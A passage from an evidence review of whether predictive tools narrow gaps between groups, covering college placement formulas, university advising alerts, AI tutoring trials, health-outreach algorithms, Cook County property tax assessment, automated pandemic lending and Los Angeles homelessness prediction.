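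### Which gaps narrowed

The formula raised college-level placement for every group the researchers examined, although the increase for men in maths was too small to distinguish from zero. The next table gives the gaps in college-level placement between groups, in percentage points, calculated from the trial's estimates for each group. A negative number means the group named second was ahead. Pell Grants are federal grants for students from lower-income families.

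| Gap | Maths, test | Maths, formula | English, test | English, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black students | 11.3 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| White and Hispanic students | −1.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Men and women | 9.0 | −3.7 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| Students without and with Pell Grants | 8.0 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 8.2 |

Bergman and colleagues found three of these changes statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Black students moved closer to White students in English, women gained on men in maths, and Hispanic students lost ground to White students in maths. The formula cut remedial credits by 0.8 for Pell recipients, who are generally poorer, and by 0.5 for other students, but it did not narrow the income gap in college-level placement and may have widened it.

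Pell status is a rough guide to income in this trial. In *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023) point out that using it limits the analysis to students who enrolled, and enrolment happened after random assignment. Even among students placed by the test alone, Pell recipients earned more college credits than non-recipients (18.9 compared with 15.1), perhaps because the non-recipients included people who never started their courses.

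Raw gaps also mix students who are ready for college-level work with students who are not. At one of the seven colleges, nearly every student qualified for the college-level course under at least one of the two methods. Because chance decided which method applied, the researchers could see how almost every kind of student performed in that course, and could compare students who were equally likely to pass. Among such students, the maths test placed Black students in the college-level course at least 15 percentage points less often than White students, and the formula reduced this disparity to 6 or 7 points. In English, the disparity fell from 21 points to less than one. For Hispanic students, it fell from 13–15 points to about 2 in maths and zero in English. The English results need some care because the formula seems to have admitted almost everyone at this college, which leaves little room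 for any disparity.

Fairer placement did not lead to a lasting reduction in achievement gaps. MDRC, a research organisation that helped run the trial, reported that over the first three terms the formula raised completion of college-level English by 7.1 percentage points among Black students, 4.5 among Pell recipients and 3.0 among students without Pell Grants. After nine terms, or four and a half years, Kopko and colleagues found that the overall gain in English had shrunk to about two points and the gain in maths was no longer statistically significant. Black students, women and Pell recipients placed by the formula were still more likely to have completed English than similar students placed by the test. But the formula's effect on them was not distinguishable from its effect on White students, men and students without Pell Grants, so there was no evidence that any completion gap had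 narrowed. About 21% of students had earned a qualification under either method.

### Better prediction or easier access

The formula could have helped by matching students to the right course or simply by letting more of them skip remedial classes. Kopko and colleagues separated these explanations by looking at students on whom the two methods disagreed. For some, the formula recommended a higher course than the test did, and for others a lower one. The table shows how following the formula instead of the test changed their results after nine terms, in percentage points:

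| | Students the formula moved up | Students the formula moved down |
|---|---|---|
| Took college-level maths | +15 | −16 |
| Completed college-level maths | +8 | −5 |
| Took college-level English | +14 | −12 |
| Completed college-level English | +7 | −7 |

Students whom the formula moved down did worse, even though it predicted who would pass more accurately than the test did. If better matching were the reason for the gains, these students should have benefited too, or at least done no worse.

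A second trial supports this reading. At five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, students could enter college-level courses if they reached a threshold on any one of several measures, such as school grades, and nobody moved down. *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) combined the two trials, covering 29,999 students. Students who moved up were about eight percentage points more likely to complete the college-level course and earned about two more credits. Those with weak school grades gained at least as much as those with strong ones. Across all students, however, the new methods had no statistically significant effect on course completion, credits or qualifications, mainly because they gave the same result as the test in 68% of English placements and 81% of maths placements.

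The combined study found no difference by race, sex or Pell eligibility in the benefit of moving up, but it could have detected only large differences, of at least 6 to 15 points. Black and Pell-eligible students were slightly more common among those who moved up than in the whole sample. Black students, for example, made up 20% of those who moved up and 17% of the sample. If everyone who moves up gains equally, this overrepresentation would narrow the gap slightly.

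The largest gains came in English, where prediction may have been worst. Colleges could train their formulas only on students whom the test had already admitted, another case of the selective labels problem. At the college where Bergman and colleagues could check, a model trained this way had an average squared error of 0.39 in English, compared with 0.23 for one trained on nearly all students. Predicting a 50% chance for everyone would have given an error of 0.25. English staff had chosen more generous cut-offs than maths staff, which seems to have mattered more than how well the formulas ranked students.

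A college could go further and place every student in college-level courses. Bergman and colleagues estimated that only 10% of students benefit from starting in remedial maths and 6% from starting in remedial English. On those figures, placing everyone in college-level courses would serve most students better than the formula does. College-level places are also easier to add than cash grants, because colleges expected to be able to move teachers from remedial courses. But the estimates come from students whom the two methods placed differently. They are much weaker evidence about students whom both methods would place in remedial courses, who made up 62% of maths placements in the combined trials.

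### Alerts to university advisers

Georgia State University had reported large improvements in student success after rebuilding its advising service around software that flags students who are going off course. It then led a trial called MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success) at 11 large public universities. The students all had low incomes or were in the first generation of their family to attend college. From autumn 2016, half of them, chosen at random, had a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who helped them plan their degrees and responded to the software's alerts. The others received the usual advising.

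*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the final results for 10,037 students. After six years, 70% of students had graduated, both in the group that received extra advice and in the group that did not. The share who had graduated or were still studying was 76% with the extra advice and 77% without it, which is not a significant difference.

Georgia State was the exception. Graduation there rose from 61% to 68%, and nearly all of the gain went to Black students:

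| Graduated within six years at Georgia State | Usual advice | MAAPS advice |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 55% | 70% |
| Other students | 68% | 69% |

The racial gap in graduation was 13 points without the programme and disappeared with it. Black students at Georgia State were as likely as other students to be taking science, technology, engineering or maths degrees (16% of each group), despite critics' worry that predictive advising steers Black students away from science towards subjects that seem easier.

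This is the most striking reduction of a gap in any of the education trials, but it comes from one university out of 11. The researchers tested two outcomes at each university and counted results as significant at the 10% level, so about two of the 22 tests would look significant by chance. They found two significant results, one at Georgia State and one at the University of California, Riverside, where the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled fell by five points. The Georgia State result has more support than that comparison suggests, because the evidence for the effect on Black students is much stronger than the 10% threshold requires. Georgia State also ran the programme for six years, while the other universities stopped after three.

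It is less clear why Black students there benefited so much. Rossman and colleagues point out that these students had more contact with advisers, averaging 23.3 interactions over four years compared with 21.2 for other students. They were also more likely to review their degree plan every year (57% compared with 47%). But a 10% difference in contact is a weak explanation for a gain of 15 points in one group and one point in the other. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the smaller caseloads and the degree planning, so even if the effect is real, prediction might have contributed little to it.

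### Why a placement changes more than an alert

An alert can help a student only if an adviser notices it and makes contact, the student responds, and the advice solves the problem. Suppose advisers follow up 70% of alerts, half of those students respond, and the help keeps one in five of those who respond on course. Then 100 alerts help seven students. Making the alerts more accurate would not fix low response rates or ineffective advice.

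Several of those links failed in MAAPS. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. At others, advisers had to search through data themselves or combine information from several systems. Eight universities added a MAAPS adviser alongside each student's existing one, and students often preferred the adviser they already had. At four universities, between a third and half of the students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person by the end of the second year. Georgia State, which already had a single central advice service, stood out for the quality of its alerts and student support, but its MAAPS advisers did not contact students more often than those elsewhere. Dropout warnings in Wisconsin's schools also depend on what staff do with them.

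A placement formula requires people to do much less. Its result determines whether a student can register for a course, so students follow the new placement without doing anything unusual. Even so, while the formula raised placement in college-level English by 32 percentage points, it raised enrolment by only 14 and first-term passes by only seven, because some students put the course off and others failed it.

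Neither approach increased the share of all students in its trial who finished a qualification. The placement formula reliably changed an early step, but students who have passed first-year English still have to pay for several more years of study, pass their other courses and fit them around a job.

### AI tutors and stronger students

Tutoring software teaches students instead of sorting them, but three trials published in 2026 give further reason to check which students benefit, as well as the average effect. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with stronger students gaining most. Such a tool could narrow the gap between pupils in a poor country and those in richer countries while widening the gap within their own classrooms.

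The two American trials found less benefit. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* found that the Khan Academy learning platform produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar with and without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Giving every student access to a tutor therefore does not guarantee that they will use it or learn more.

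### Choosing peer leaders for HIV prevention

Homeless young people have a much higher risk of HIV infection than their peers, and they disproportionately belong to racial, ethnic and gender minorities. One way to reach them is to train a few as peer leaders, who encourage their friends to use condoms and get tested. Health workers usually pick the young people with the most friends, which can waste effort because popular people often know each other. Two leaders with ten friends each, eight of them shared, reach 12 people, while two leaders with seven friends each and none in common reach 14.

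In *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth* (2020), Wilder and colleagues tested an algorithm that chooses peer leaders by their combined influence across the social network. The trial enrolled 713 young people at drop-in centres in a large American city. It compared a group whose leaders were chosen by the algorithm with a group whose leaders were chosen by the usual method and a group with no peer leaders. Key behaviours that spread HIV fell significantly in the algorithm's group but not in the other two.

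That pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a risky behaviour falls by ten percentage points in one group and six in another, each with a margin of error of eight points. Only the first fall is statistically significant, but the difference between the two falls is four points with a margin of error of about 11, so the two methods might work equally well. Because peer leaders influence everyone around them, researchers also have to compare whole social groups, which may differ from the start.

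The trial measured behaviour, not HIV infections, and its result is an average for a very disadvantaged group. If the effect is real, it probably narrows the gap in risk between homeless young people and others. However, the trial did not measure that gap or show whether the most isolated benefited as much as the well connected.

### Deciding which mothers to call

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and the charity has too few staff to call them all. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), Mate, Madaan and colleagues tested an algorithm that predicts whose listening would improve most after a call from a health worker. The study covered 23,003 women for seven weeks. Listening fell about 30% less in the group that used the algorithm than in the comparison groups.

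Listening shows that the programme reached a mother, but not that she changed what she does or that her health or her baby's improved. The main result is again an average across a group with limited resources. As with the Kenyan cash grants, selecting women by expected benefit could miss some of those in greatest need, such as a mother who shares a phone or works long hours and so is less likely to start listening again after a call.

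### Eye examinations without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early detection can prevent blindness. Young people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but these usually require a separate appointment with a specialist, which is harder for families who lack transport or time off work. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) used software that analyses photographs of the retina and gives a result during an ordinary visit to a diabetes clinic. They randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to receive either this examination or a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why eye examinations matter.

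Within six months, all 81 patients in the software group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the 83 patients the clinic referred. This completion rate was the trial's main outcome, and the effect on it was by far the largest found in the three health trials. The prediction replaced the scarce part of the service rather than rationing the service.

The trial compared average completion rates, but the software group's rate of 100% means that it had no gap in completion between richer and poorer patients or between racial groups. Gaps could reappear at the next step. The software found a possible problem in 25 patients, but only 16 of them saw a specialist. Seeing one required a separate appointment, the same step that most of the referred patients had missed, and an examination protects a patient's sight only if treatment follows when it is needed.

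## Property tax assessment and automated lending before and after the change

Tax offices and banks rarely run randomised trials. They usually change a system for everyone at once, so researchers have to compare results before and after. Cook County in Illinois, which includes Chicago, replaced its formulas for valuing homes with a machine-learning model. During the pandemic, some small American banks replaced manual loan processing with software. A gap narrowed in both cases, but only the bank study had a comparison group that did not change.

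### How assessments overcharge the owners of cheaper homes

American local governments collect about $500 billion a year in property taxes, according to Farmer (2023), in *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System*. Each owner is supposed to pay in proportion to the market value of their property. Few homes sell each year, so an official called an assessor estimates what the others are worth. Assessments are regressive when they are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, relative to sale prices. Owners of cheap homes then pay a higher effective rate, which is the tax as a share of the home's market value.

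Suppose a town has two houses and needs to raise $10,000:

| | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Assessed value | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| Assessment ratio (assessed value ÷ sale price) | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Tax | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Effective rate | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Tax if both assessments were correct | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The town needs a fixed sum, so the $500 that the owner of House B avoids falls on the owner of House A.

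Civic Consulting Alliance's *Residential Property Assessment in Cook County* (2018), an official review by a non-profit consultancy, uses three standard measures:

- The coefficient of dispersion (COD) is the average percentage distance between homes' assessment ratios and the median ratio. It should be between 5 and 15.
- The price-related differential (PRD) is the average ratio divided by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. It should be between 0.98 and 1.03, and a higher figure means that assessments are regressive.
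- The price-related bias (PRB) estimates how much the ratio changes when a home's value doubles. It should be between −0.05 and 0.05. A PRB of −0.24 means that the owner of a $600,000 home pays an effective rate 24% lower than the owner of a $300,000 home.

In the two-house town, the average ratio is 1.05 and the ratio of the totals is $480,000 ÷ $500,000, or 0.96. The PRD is therefore 1.09, well above the limit. The COD is about 14, within its target range, so an assessor can meet the standard for consistency and still overcharge the owners of cheap homes.

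Corruption and legal caps on yearly increases can both make assessments regressive. But Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, consider poor data and simple models the most important causes today. A buyer walks through a house before making an offer, whereas an assessor may know little more than its size and age. If two houses look identical on paper, but one is dilapidated inside and worth $100,000 while the other is renovated and worth $300,000, a model will value both at around $200,000. The owner of the cheaper house will then pay too much tax. Proxy means tests produce estimates that bunch around the average in the same way.

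*Reassessing the Property Tax* (Berry, 2021) uses millions of home sales to show that regressive assessments are typical across the United States. *The Assessment Gap* estimates that the median minority homeowner pays an extra $300–390 a year in property tax, partly because assessments do not adjust enough for differences between neighbourhoods.

### Cook County's old system

Until 2017, Cook County's assessor valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township. Staff then reviewed the results by hand, and owners could appeal first to the assessor and then to a separately elected Board of Review. The 2018 review measured Chicago's assessments at each stage of the 2015 reassessment:

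| Stage | COD | PRD | PRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 38 | 1.33 | −0.36 |
| After staff review | 24 | 1.14 | −0.21 |
| After appeals to the assessor | 24 | 1.15 | −0.22 |
| After appeals to the Board of Review | 25 | 1.18 | −0.24 |

Staff review seemed to correct much of the model's regressivity, and appeals then restored some of it. But the reviewers found signs that staff had adjusted recently sold homes differently from other homes. Because all three measures rely on sold homes, the true results after staff review were probably worse than those in the table.

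The office already had a better model, which Christopher Berry, a professor at the University of Chicago, and the consultant Robert Weissbourd had built for a previous assessor, James Houlihan. It took more account of location and renovation. University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment* recounts that the office, by then under Joe Berrios, publicly called the new model better by every measure, and that Weissbourd spent weeks training its staff. Jason Grotto, a reporter at the Chicago Tribune, later obtained the office's code and found that it was still using the old model. Berry suspects that Berrios avoided the new one because it would have raised taxes in wealthy areas. After the Tribune and ProPublica published their investigation, Berrios lost the 2018 Democratic primary to Fritz Kaegi, who became assessor.

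### The new valuation model

Kaegi hired data scientists, who used a mixture of linear regression and machine learning in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they introduced a single machine-learning model for the whole county. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree-based model can assign an extra bedroom a higher value on one street than on another, whereas a simple linear regression adds the same amount everywhere in a township.

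The Cook County Assessor's Office publishes the code and documentation for its home valuation model in *ccao-data/model-res-avm*. The office trains the model on about 400,000 sales over nine years and uses it to value about 1.1 million homes, excluding condominiums, which have their own model. The model uses around 100 facts about each property, including its size, exact location, flood risk, school district and neighbourhood Census data. To test the model, the office trains it on older sales and checks its predictions against the most recent 10% of sales. Staff review the values by hand before sending them to owners.

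Kaegi told a panel that earlier valuations had grouped Hyde Park, where houses easily sold for more than $700,000, with neighbouring Woodlawn, where most sold for less than $500,000. He estimated that using finer location data to separate such areas removed about half of the previous bias.

The model still can't distinguish a derelict interior from a renovated one. The office has no access to the inside of homes, and its records list over 98% of properties as in the same condition. Kaegi asked federal agencies to release mortgage appraisal data, which would help fill this gap.

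### Berry's evaluation

Berry evaluated Kaegi's assessments from 2019 to 2024 in a study that the assessor's office neither commissioned nor funded. *U. of C. study finds Kaegi made property assessments fairer* (Sawyer, 2025) reproduces a detailed news account of the study. Cook County is supposed to assess homes at 10% of their market value. In Berrios's final years, excluding condominiums, the cheapest 5% of homes were assessed at 12.5% of their sale prices and the most expensive 5% at 8.2%. The owner of a typical home in the cheapest group therefore paid about 1.5 times the effective tax rate of an owner in the most expensive group.

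Berry found that this shifting of tax from expensive homes to cheaper ones almost disappeared under Kaegi. Every price group was within 10% of its correct share, and if anything, owners of the most expensive homes paid slightly too much. The Cook County Assessor's Office reported in *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025) that owners of the cheapest 70% of homes paid $1.9 billion less than they would have under the previous system.

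An earlier study by Berry, which Portside describes, shows how such estimates are made. He used the tax bills of homes that had sold to calculate a fair citywide rate, then compared the actual bills with what owners would have paid at that rate. In the two-house town, the fair rate is 2% and the owner of House A pays $500 too much. Adding up these differences for all cheaper homes gives the amount of tax that regressive assessments shifted onto their owners. Comparing the totals under two assessors gives an estimate of the saving.

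News reports describe the $1.9 billion differently. The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025) describes it as the amount shifted onto the cheaper 70% of homes between 2010 and 2018. The two descriptions are compatible if the overcharge was about $1.9 billion under Berrios and close to zero under Kaegi. Either way, the figure concerns the division of the tax among homeowners, and their bills did not necessarily fall by that amount, since local governments could raise taxes and businesses could pay a smaller share.

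Assessments became fairer but fell further below market value. The median ratio of assessment to sale price fell from 8.8% under Berrios to 8.6% in Kaegi's first term and 8.2% in his second. Berry suggests that the office expected the pandemic to reduce prices more than it did, and that assessments lag behind a rising market. If the office undervalues every home by the same percentage, no homeowner gains at another's expense, but some of the tax moves from homes to businesses.

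### How much of the improvement came from the model

A more accurate model couldn't improve assessments while Berrios's office left it unused, so new leadership was a necessary part of the change. However, improvement may have started before Kaegi took over. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Assessor’s Office releases improved residential assessment model used for 2018 Triennial Reassessment* reports that Berrios's office had already used a better regression for Chicago in 2018, with outside help, and said that it met industry standards.

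A study by the International Association of Assessing Officers found that Kaegi's first reassessment, of the northern suburbs in 2019, also met standards for accuracy and equity. The office had not yet introduced the county-wide model. That result is weak evidence of a turnaround, though, because the northern suburbs had been close to the standards under the old system, with a PRD of 1.05 after appeals.

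Most of the later improvement must have come from the office's own valuations, since Berry found it before owners had appealed. His early analysis of the 2022 assessments showed that the office had almost stopped valuing cheaper homes at 25% or even 45% above market price. These valuations combined a new algorithm with better location data, stricter checks on the sales used to train it, and staff review. The office reports that the county-wide model outperformed separate township models, but that comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect on regressivity. Researchers could measure that effect by running the old and new methods on the same sales, and the office has published code for both.

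Berry's evaluation also had no comparison county. But a national improvement is unlikely to explain the change, because Smith and colleagues found regressive assessments in 98% of counties between 2018 and 2023.

Appeals also fell, from 534,179 in 2018 to 373,911 in 2021, both years in which the office reassessed Chicago. Kaegi's 2024 presentation, *Under the Radar*, attributed the decline largely to more accurate home assessments. Fewer appeals could also make taxes fairer, because between 2021 and 2023 owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

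### How appeals and business property offset the gains

Appeals by businesses move much more money. Under Kaegi's 2021 valuations, homes would have made up 46.2% of Chicago's property tax base. After the Board of Review decided the appeals, they made up 52.8%. After the 2024 reassessment, the board cut commercial values by 17% and residential values by 1%, which raised homeowners' expected share from about 49% to 54%, according to The Real Deal's *Chicago Homeowners to Pay Majority of Property Taxes* (2025).

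The Cook County Treasurer's Office found that businesses received nearly 90% of the reductions in assessed value that owners won on appeal from 2021 to 2023. Appeals over those three years added more than $1.9 billion to homeowners' taxes. That amount happens to be close to Berry's estimated saving, but one can't be subtracted from the other because the Treasurer's figure covers all homeowners and a shorter period. Still, a homeowner whose assessment became fairer could easily have received a higher bill.

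Berry did not examine whether the assessor's commercial values were more accurate than the board's. A separate county study found that commercial properties, especially the most valuable ones, were typically valued below market after appeals, so the board seems to have cut values too far. The study also found that some of the assessor's own values were too low, as GlobeSt's *Cook County Wrestles Over CRE Property Valuations* (2025) reports.

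The two offices have since agreed more often. In the northern suburbs, appeals reduced commercial values by 14% in the 2025 reassessment, down from 20% in 2022. But homes made up 68% of the tax base there, according to *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2026).

Accurate assessments can also hurt poor owners whose neighbourhoods become more expensive. Quig and Nitkin (2025), in *Brace For Impact*, report that assessments doubled for 37,000 homes in historically neglected parts of Chicago's South and West sides, partly because investors were buying there. An owner whose house has doubled in value is wealthier but may have no extra income to pay the tax. A better valuation model cannot solve that problem, but a tax exemption or a deferral until the house is sold could.

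Kaegi lost the March 2026 Democratic primary to Patrick Hynes, who had left the assessor's office in 2020, frustrated with Kaegi's leadership (Quig, 2026, *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board*). Hynes won the general election in November and told WTTW News that his office would soon have to reassess Chicago (*Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens*, 2026). That reassessment will be an early test of whether the improvement Kaegi made can last after he leaves office.

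### Evidence from other counties

Smith, Berry and colleagues tested whether better models would make property taxes fairer elsewhere. They used 26 million sales of single-family homes in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. Counties with more accurate assessments tended to have less regressive ones.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee greater fairness. For two models with the same average error, and with prices on a logarithmic scale, the paper's result implies that:

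Gain in fairness ∝ fall in average squared error + rise in the variance of the estimates

A model that values the dilapidated and the renovated house at $200,000 each has no variance in its estimates, while one that values them at $150,000 and $250,000 is more accurate and fairer. Appeals can make assessments less fair. When wealthy owners correct only the assessments that are too high, average accuracy improves, but the assessed values of expensive homes move closer to those of cheap ones and the tax becomes more regressive.

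In the first simulation, the researchers compared a model that used three facts about each property with one that used every fact available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

That test started from a deliberately weak model, so the researchers also tried to improve on counties' actual assessments. They trained one model on existing assessments and the timing of sales, and another on the same data plus Census data on neighbourhoods. They left out 17 states that cap increases in assessments. Adding Census data significantly improved both accuracy and fairness in 229 of the remaining 1,619 counties, and improved one but worsened the other in nine. It made no clear difference in the rest, about 85% of the counties.

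Using the Census data tended to lower assessments in poorer neighbourhoods and in those where more than about 30% of residents were Black. The researchers did not know the race or income of individual owners, so richer residents of those neighbourhoods may have received some of the benefit. These findings also come from re-analyses, and assessors may be slow to act on them. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation models. The most common reason for not using them was a belief that existing methods worked at least as well.

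### Automated lenders and pandemic business loans

Some banks became fairer without making better predictions. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which the American government used to support small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans, and the government fully guaranteed them. Each loan was two and a half times the firm's monthly payroll, and the terms were the same for everyone. By January 2022 the government had forgiven 81% of the loans, which turned them into grants, so getting one was a much clearer benefit than getting an ordinary loan.

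Lenders could not keep up with demand, and the first $349 billion ran out in 13 days. They had to decide whose applications to process first, with little official guidance. The researchers estimated business owners' race from their names and locations, and found similar results among owners who had reported their own race.

Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the PPP loans made by fintechs, online lenders that had largely automated the process. They received 6.2% of those made by the four largest banks and 3.3% of those made by small banks, which relied most on manual work. Fintechs made 17.4% of all PPP loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned borrowers were 40 percentage points more likely than other borrowers to get their loan from a fintech. Among firms of similar size, location and industry, the difference was about 12 points.

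Fintechs differ from banks in many ways, so the stronger evidence comes from small banks that automated during the programme by hiring a software company to process applications. Before automating, these banks made 4.4% of their loans to Black-owned firms. That share then rose by six percentage points relative to comparable banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for loan and firm characteristics.

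Howell and colleagues propose three ways in which automation helped:

- It made small loans worthwhile. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on loans up to $350,000, or $500 on a $10,000 loan and $5,000 on a $100,000 loan. Processing both by hand might take similar effort, and Black-owned firms more often needed small loans.
- It let lenders serve areas where they had no branches, and firms in those areas were more likely to be Black-owned.
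- It gave staff less opportunity to discriminate when they chose which applications to process. Automation raised lending to Black-owned firms more in places with greater hostility towards Black people, according to measures such as racist internet searches and tests of bias.

The study also included data on loan applications. Lendio, an online marketplace, sent about 280,000 applications to banks and fintechs almost at random, and applicants could not choose between the two. At banks, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan, but there was no gap at fintechs. Black-owned firms whose applications went to a bank were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no PPP loan from any lender.

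Banks favoured their existing customers, but neither this nor differences in firms' revenues explained the racial pattern. The researchers also tested whether differences in fraud rates, combined with stricter checks at small banks, could explain it, and found no evidence that they did. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

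The government guarantee makes discrimination easier to identify, because lenders could not cite default risk as a reason to reject firms. It also limits what the study can show about ordinary credit. The software took in applications and verified payrolls, whereas the cash-flow credit models that other researchers have tested predict who will repay. An ordinary lender that automated its paperwork could process small loans cheaply and give staff less room to discriminate, but still reject many Black business owners if its model rated them as risky because of short credit histories.

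## Deployed risk scores in social services and schools without randomisation

Social services and schools use predictions to identify people who have not asked for help. Los Angeles County phones people it predicts are likely to lose their homes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families reported for neglect, and Wisconsin flags children who may not finish high school on time. No randomised trial has yet reported results for any of the three, so the evidence comes from weaker comparisons.

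### Finding people before they become homeless

Homelessness prevention programmes usually wait for people to come forward, but Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit looks for people at risk in records the county has linked across 11 agencies. The records cover health care, mental health, benefits, arrests, probation and homelessness services. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built a model that uses an anonymised copy of these records to predict who will become homeless. Staff pick people at random from the resulting high-risk list and try to contact them.

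*Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who enrol have a case manager for four to six months. Each case manager looks after about 15 clients, negotiates with landlords and helps clients obtain benefits or treatment. Participants also receive an average of $6,469 towards rent, bills, food, transport or debts. Including staff, the programme costs a little over $12,000 per household.

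According to California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, people on the model's list become homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of everyone eligible. If 70 of 1,000 eligible people were going to become homeless, a list of 110 names with that accuracy would include about 26 of them and miss the other 44. So 24% of the people on the list would become homeless, compared with 7% of everyone eligible. In the lab's test, the list missed 56% of the Black people who became homeless, 63% of the White people and 65% of the Hispanic people. The lab did not correct the model's slightly better performance for Black people, because they have historically faced a greater risk of homelessness.

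The model can only find people who have recently used a county service. Nearly everyone staff tried to contact in the early group had received food assistance in the previous five years, so the list does identify poor people. About 73% also had a record of homelessness in the county's welfare data from those years, which means the programme is often trying to prevent a return to homelessness. In 2019 data, only 42 of the 10,672 people on the high-risk list were among the 2,522 enrolled in other prevention programmes. The lab concludes that the model finds people whom other programmes don't reach, but the overlap is small partly because the model excludes anyone who has recently enrolled in homelessness services.

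### Why people who enrolled might have done better anyway

Between May 2022 and February 2023, staff tried to contact 1,620 people from the list. They enrolled 335. The other 1,285 could not be reached, turned out to be ineligible or said no. Blackwell and colleagues compared the two groups over the following 18 months, after adjusting for differences in the county's records:

| Outcome within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled | Relative difference |
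|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter or street-outreach services | 1.8% | 6.2% | −71% |
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | −14% |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% | −43% |
| Jail booking | 8.1% | 13.9% | −42% |
| Emergency or inpatient care in county hospitals | 15.2% | 16.6% | −8% |

The 71% and 14% figures both represent a difference of just over four percentage points. About six of the people enrolled used a shelter or outreach service, compared with about 21 expected at the comparison group's rate. The model predicts the broader measure, any record of homelessness, which is also the main outcome of the county's trial. The difference on that measure was not statistically significant.

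Self-selection could produce results like these even if the programme did nothing. Suppose 800 of 1,600 people on a list have a settled home and a working phone, and 1% of them will need a shelter. The other 800 are being evicted, and 10% of them will need one. Staff enrol 280 people from the settled group but only 40 from the group being evicted, who are harder to reach. About 2.1% of the enrolled people will then use a shelter, compared with 6.3% of the rest, so enrolment would appear to cut shelter use by two-thirds.

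The county's records don't show whether someone was facing eviction when staff called, so the researchers could not adjust for it. The records do show other differences between the two groups. For example, among people who enrolled, 24% had a felony booking in the previous five years, compared with 32% among those who did not. Blackwell and colleagues suspect that such differences explain the lower rates of arrest and mental health crises, even after adjustment.

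A second analysis is less vulnerable to this problem. Managers had assigned people to case managers at random, apart from matching on family type and language. Some case managers enrolled a larger share of their people than others, and the people assigned to them had better outcomes. This resembles the comparison of strict and lenient judges in the New York bail study, but the judges there only decided on release. A case manager who is good at enrolling people may also be good at helping them, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of enrolment.

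### What the Los Angeles trial will settle

In February 2023 the county began randomly assigning people on the list either to outreach or to a control group that staff don't contact. The trial compares the whole outreach group with the whole control group, whether or not people enrolled, so people who are easy to reach can't distort the result. But those who never enrol dilute the measured effect. If enrolment cut homelessness by 4.3 percentage points and 35% of the outreach group enrolled, the groups would differ by only 1.5 points. The researchers therefore need about 1,000 enrolled people and 18 months of follow-up, and they expect results in 2027.

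The trial should establish whether contacting people on the list prevents homelessness. It also assigns households at random to a lower or higher limit on financial aid, which could show whether more money helps. It won't show whether the model selects people better than a simpler method, because both groups come from the same list. The trial of Togo's emergency payments had the same limitation.

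The county has raised enrolment from 21% to 35% by changing how it contacts people. It hired outreach specialists, asked other county staff who knew the person to help, and called once a week instead of every three days because staff felt that frequent calls made the offer look like a scam.

Enrolment was also uneven. The published figures for the early group imply that about 28% of the Black people on the contact list enrolled, compared with 16% of Latino people and 11% of people recorded as Spanish-speaking. These differences add to those in the model. If staff called everyone on the list and enrolled each group at those rates, they would reach about 12% of the Black people who were going to become homeless (44% × 28%) and 6% of the Latino people (35% × 16%). Most of that gap comes from enrolment, which a check of the model alone would not measure.

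### How Allegheny County screens reports of neglect

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, but staff can choose whether to investigate most reports of neglect. Like the score in the Colorado trial, the tool's score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts a child's removal from home within two years. It uses birth records and records from child protection, courts, jails and other county services, but not race. If several children live in the home, staff see only the highest score.

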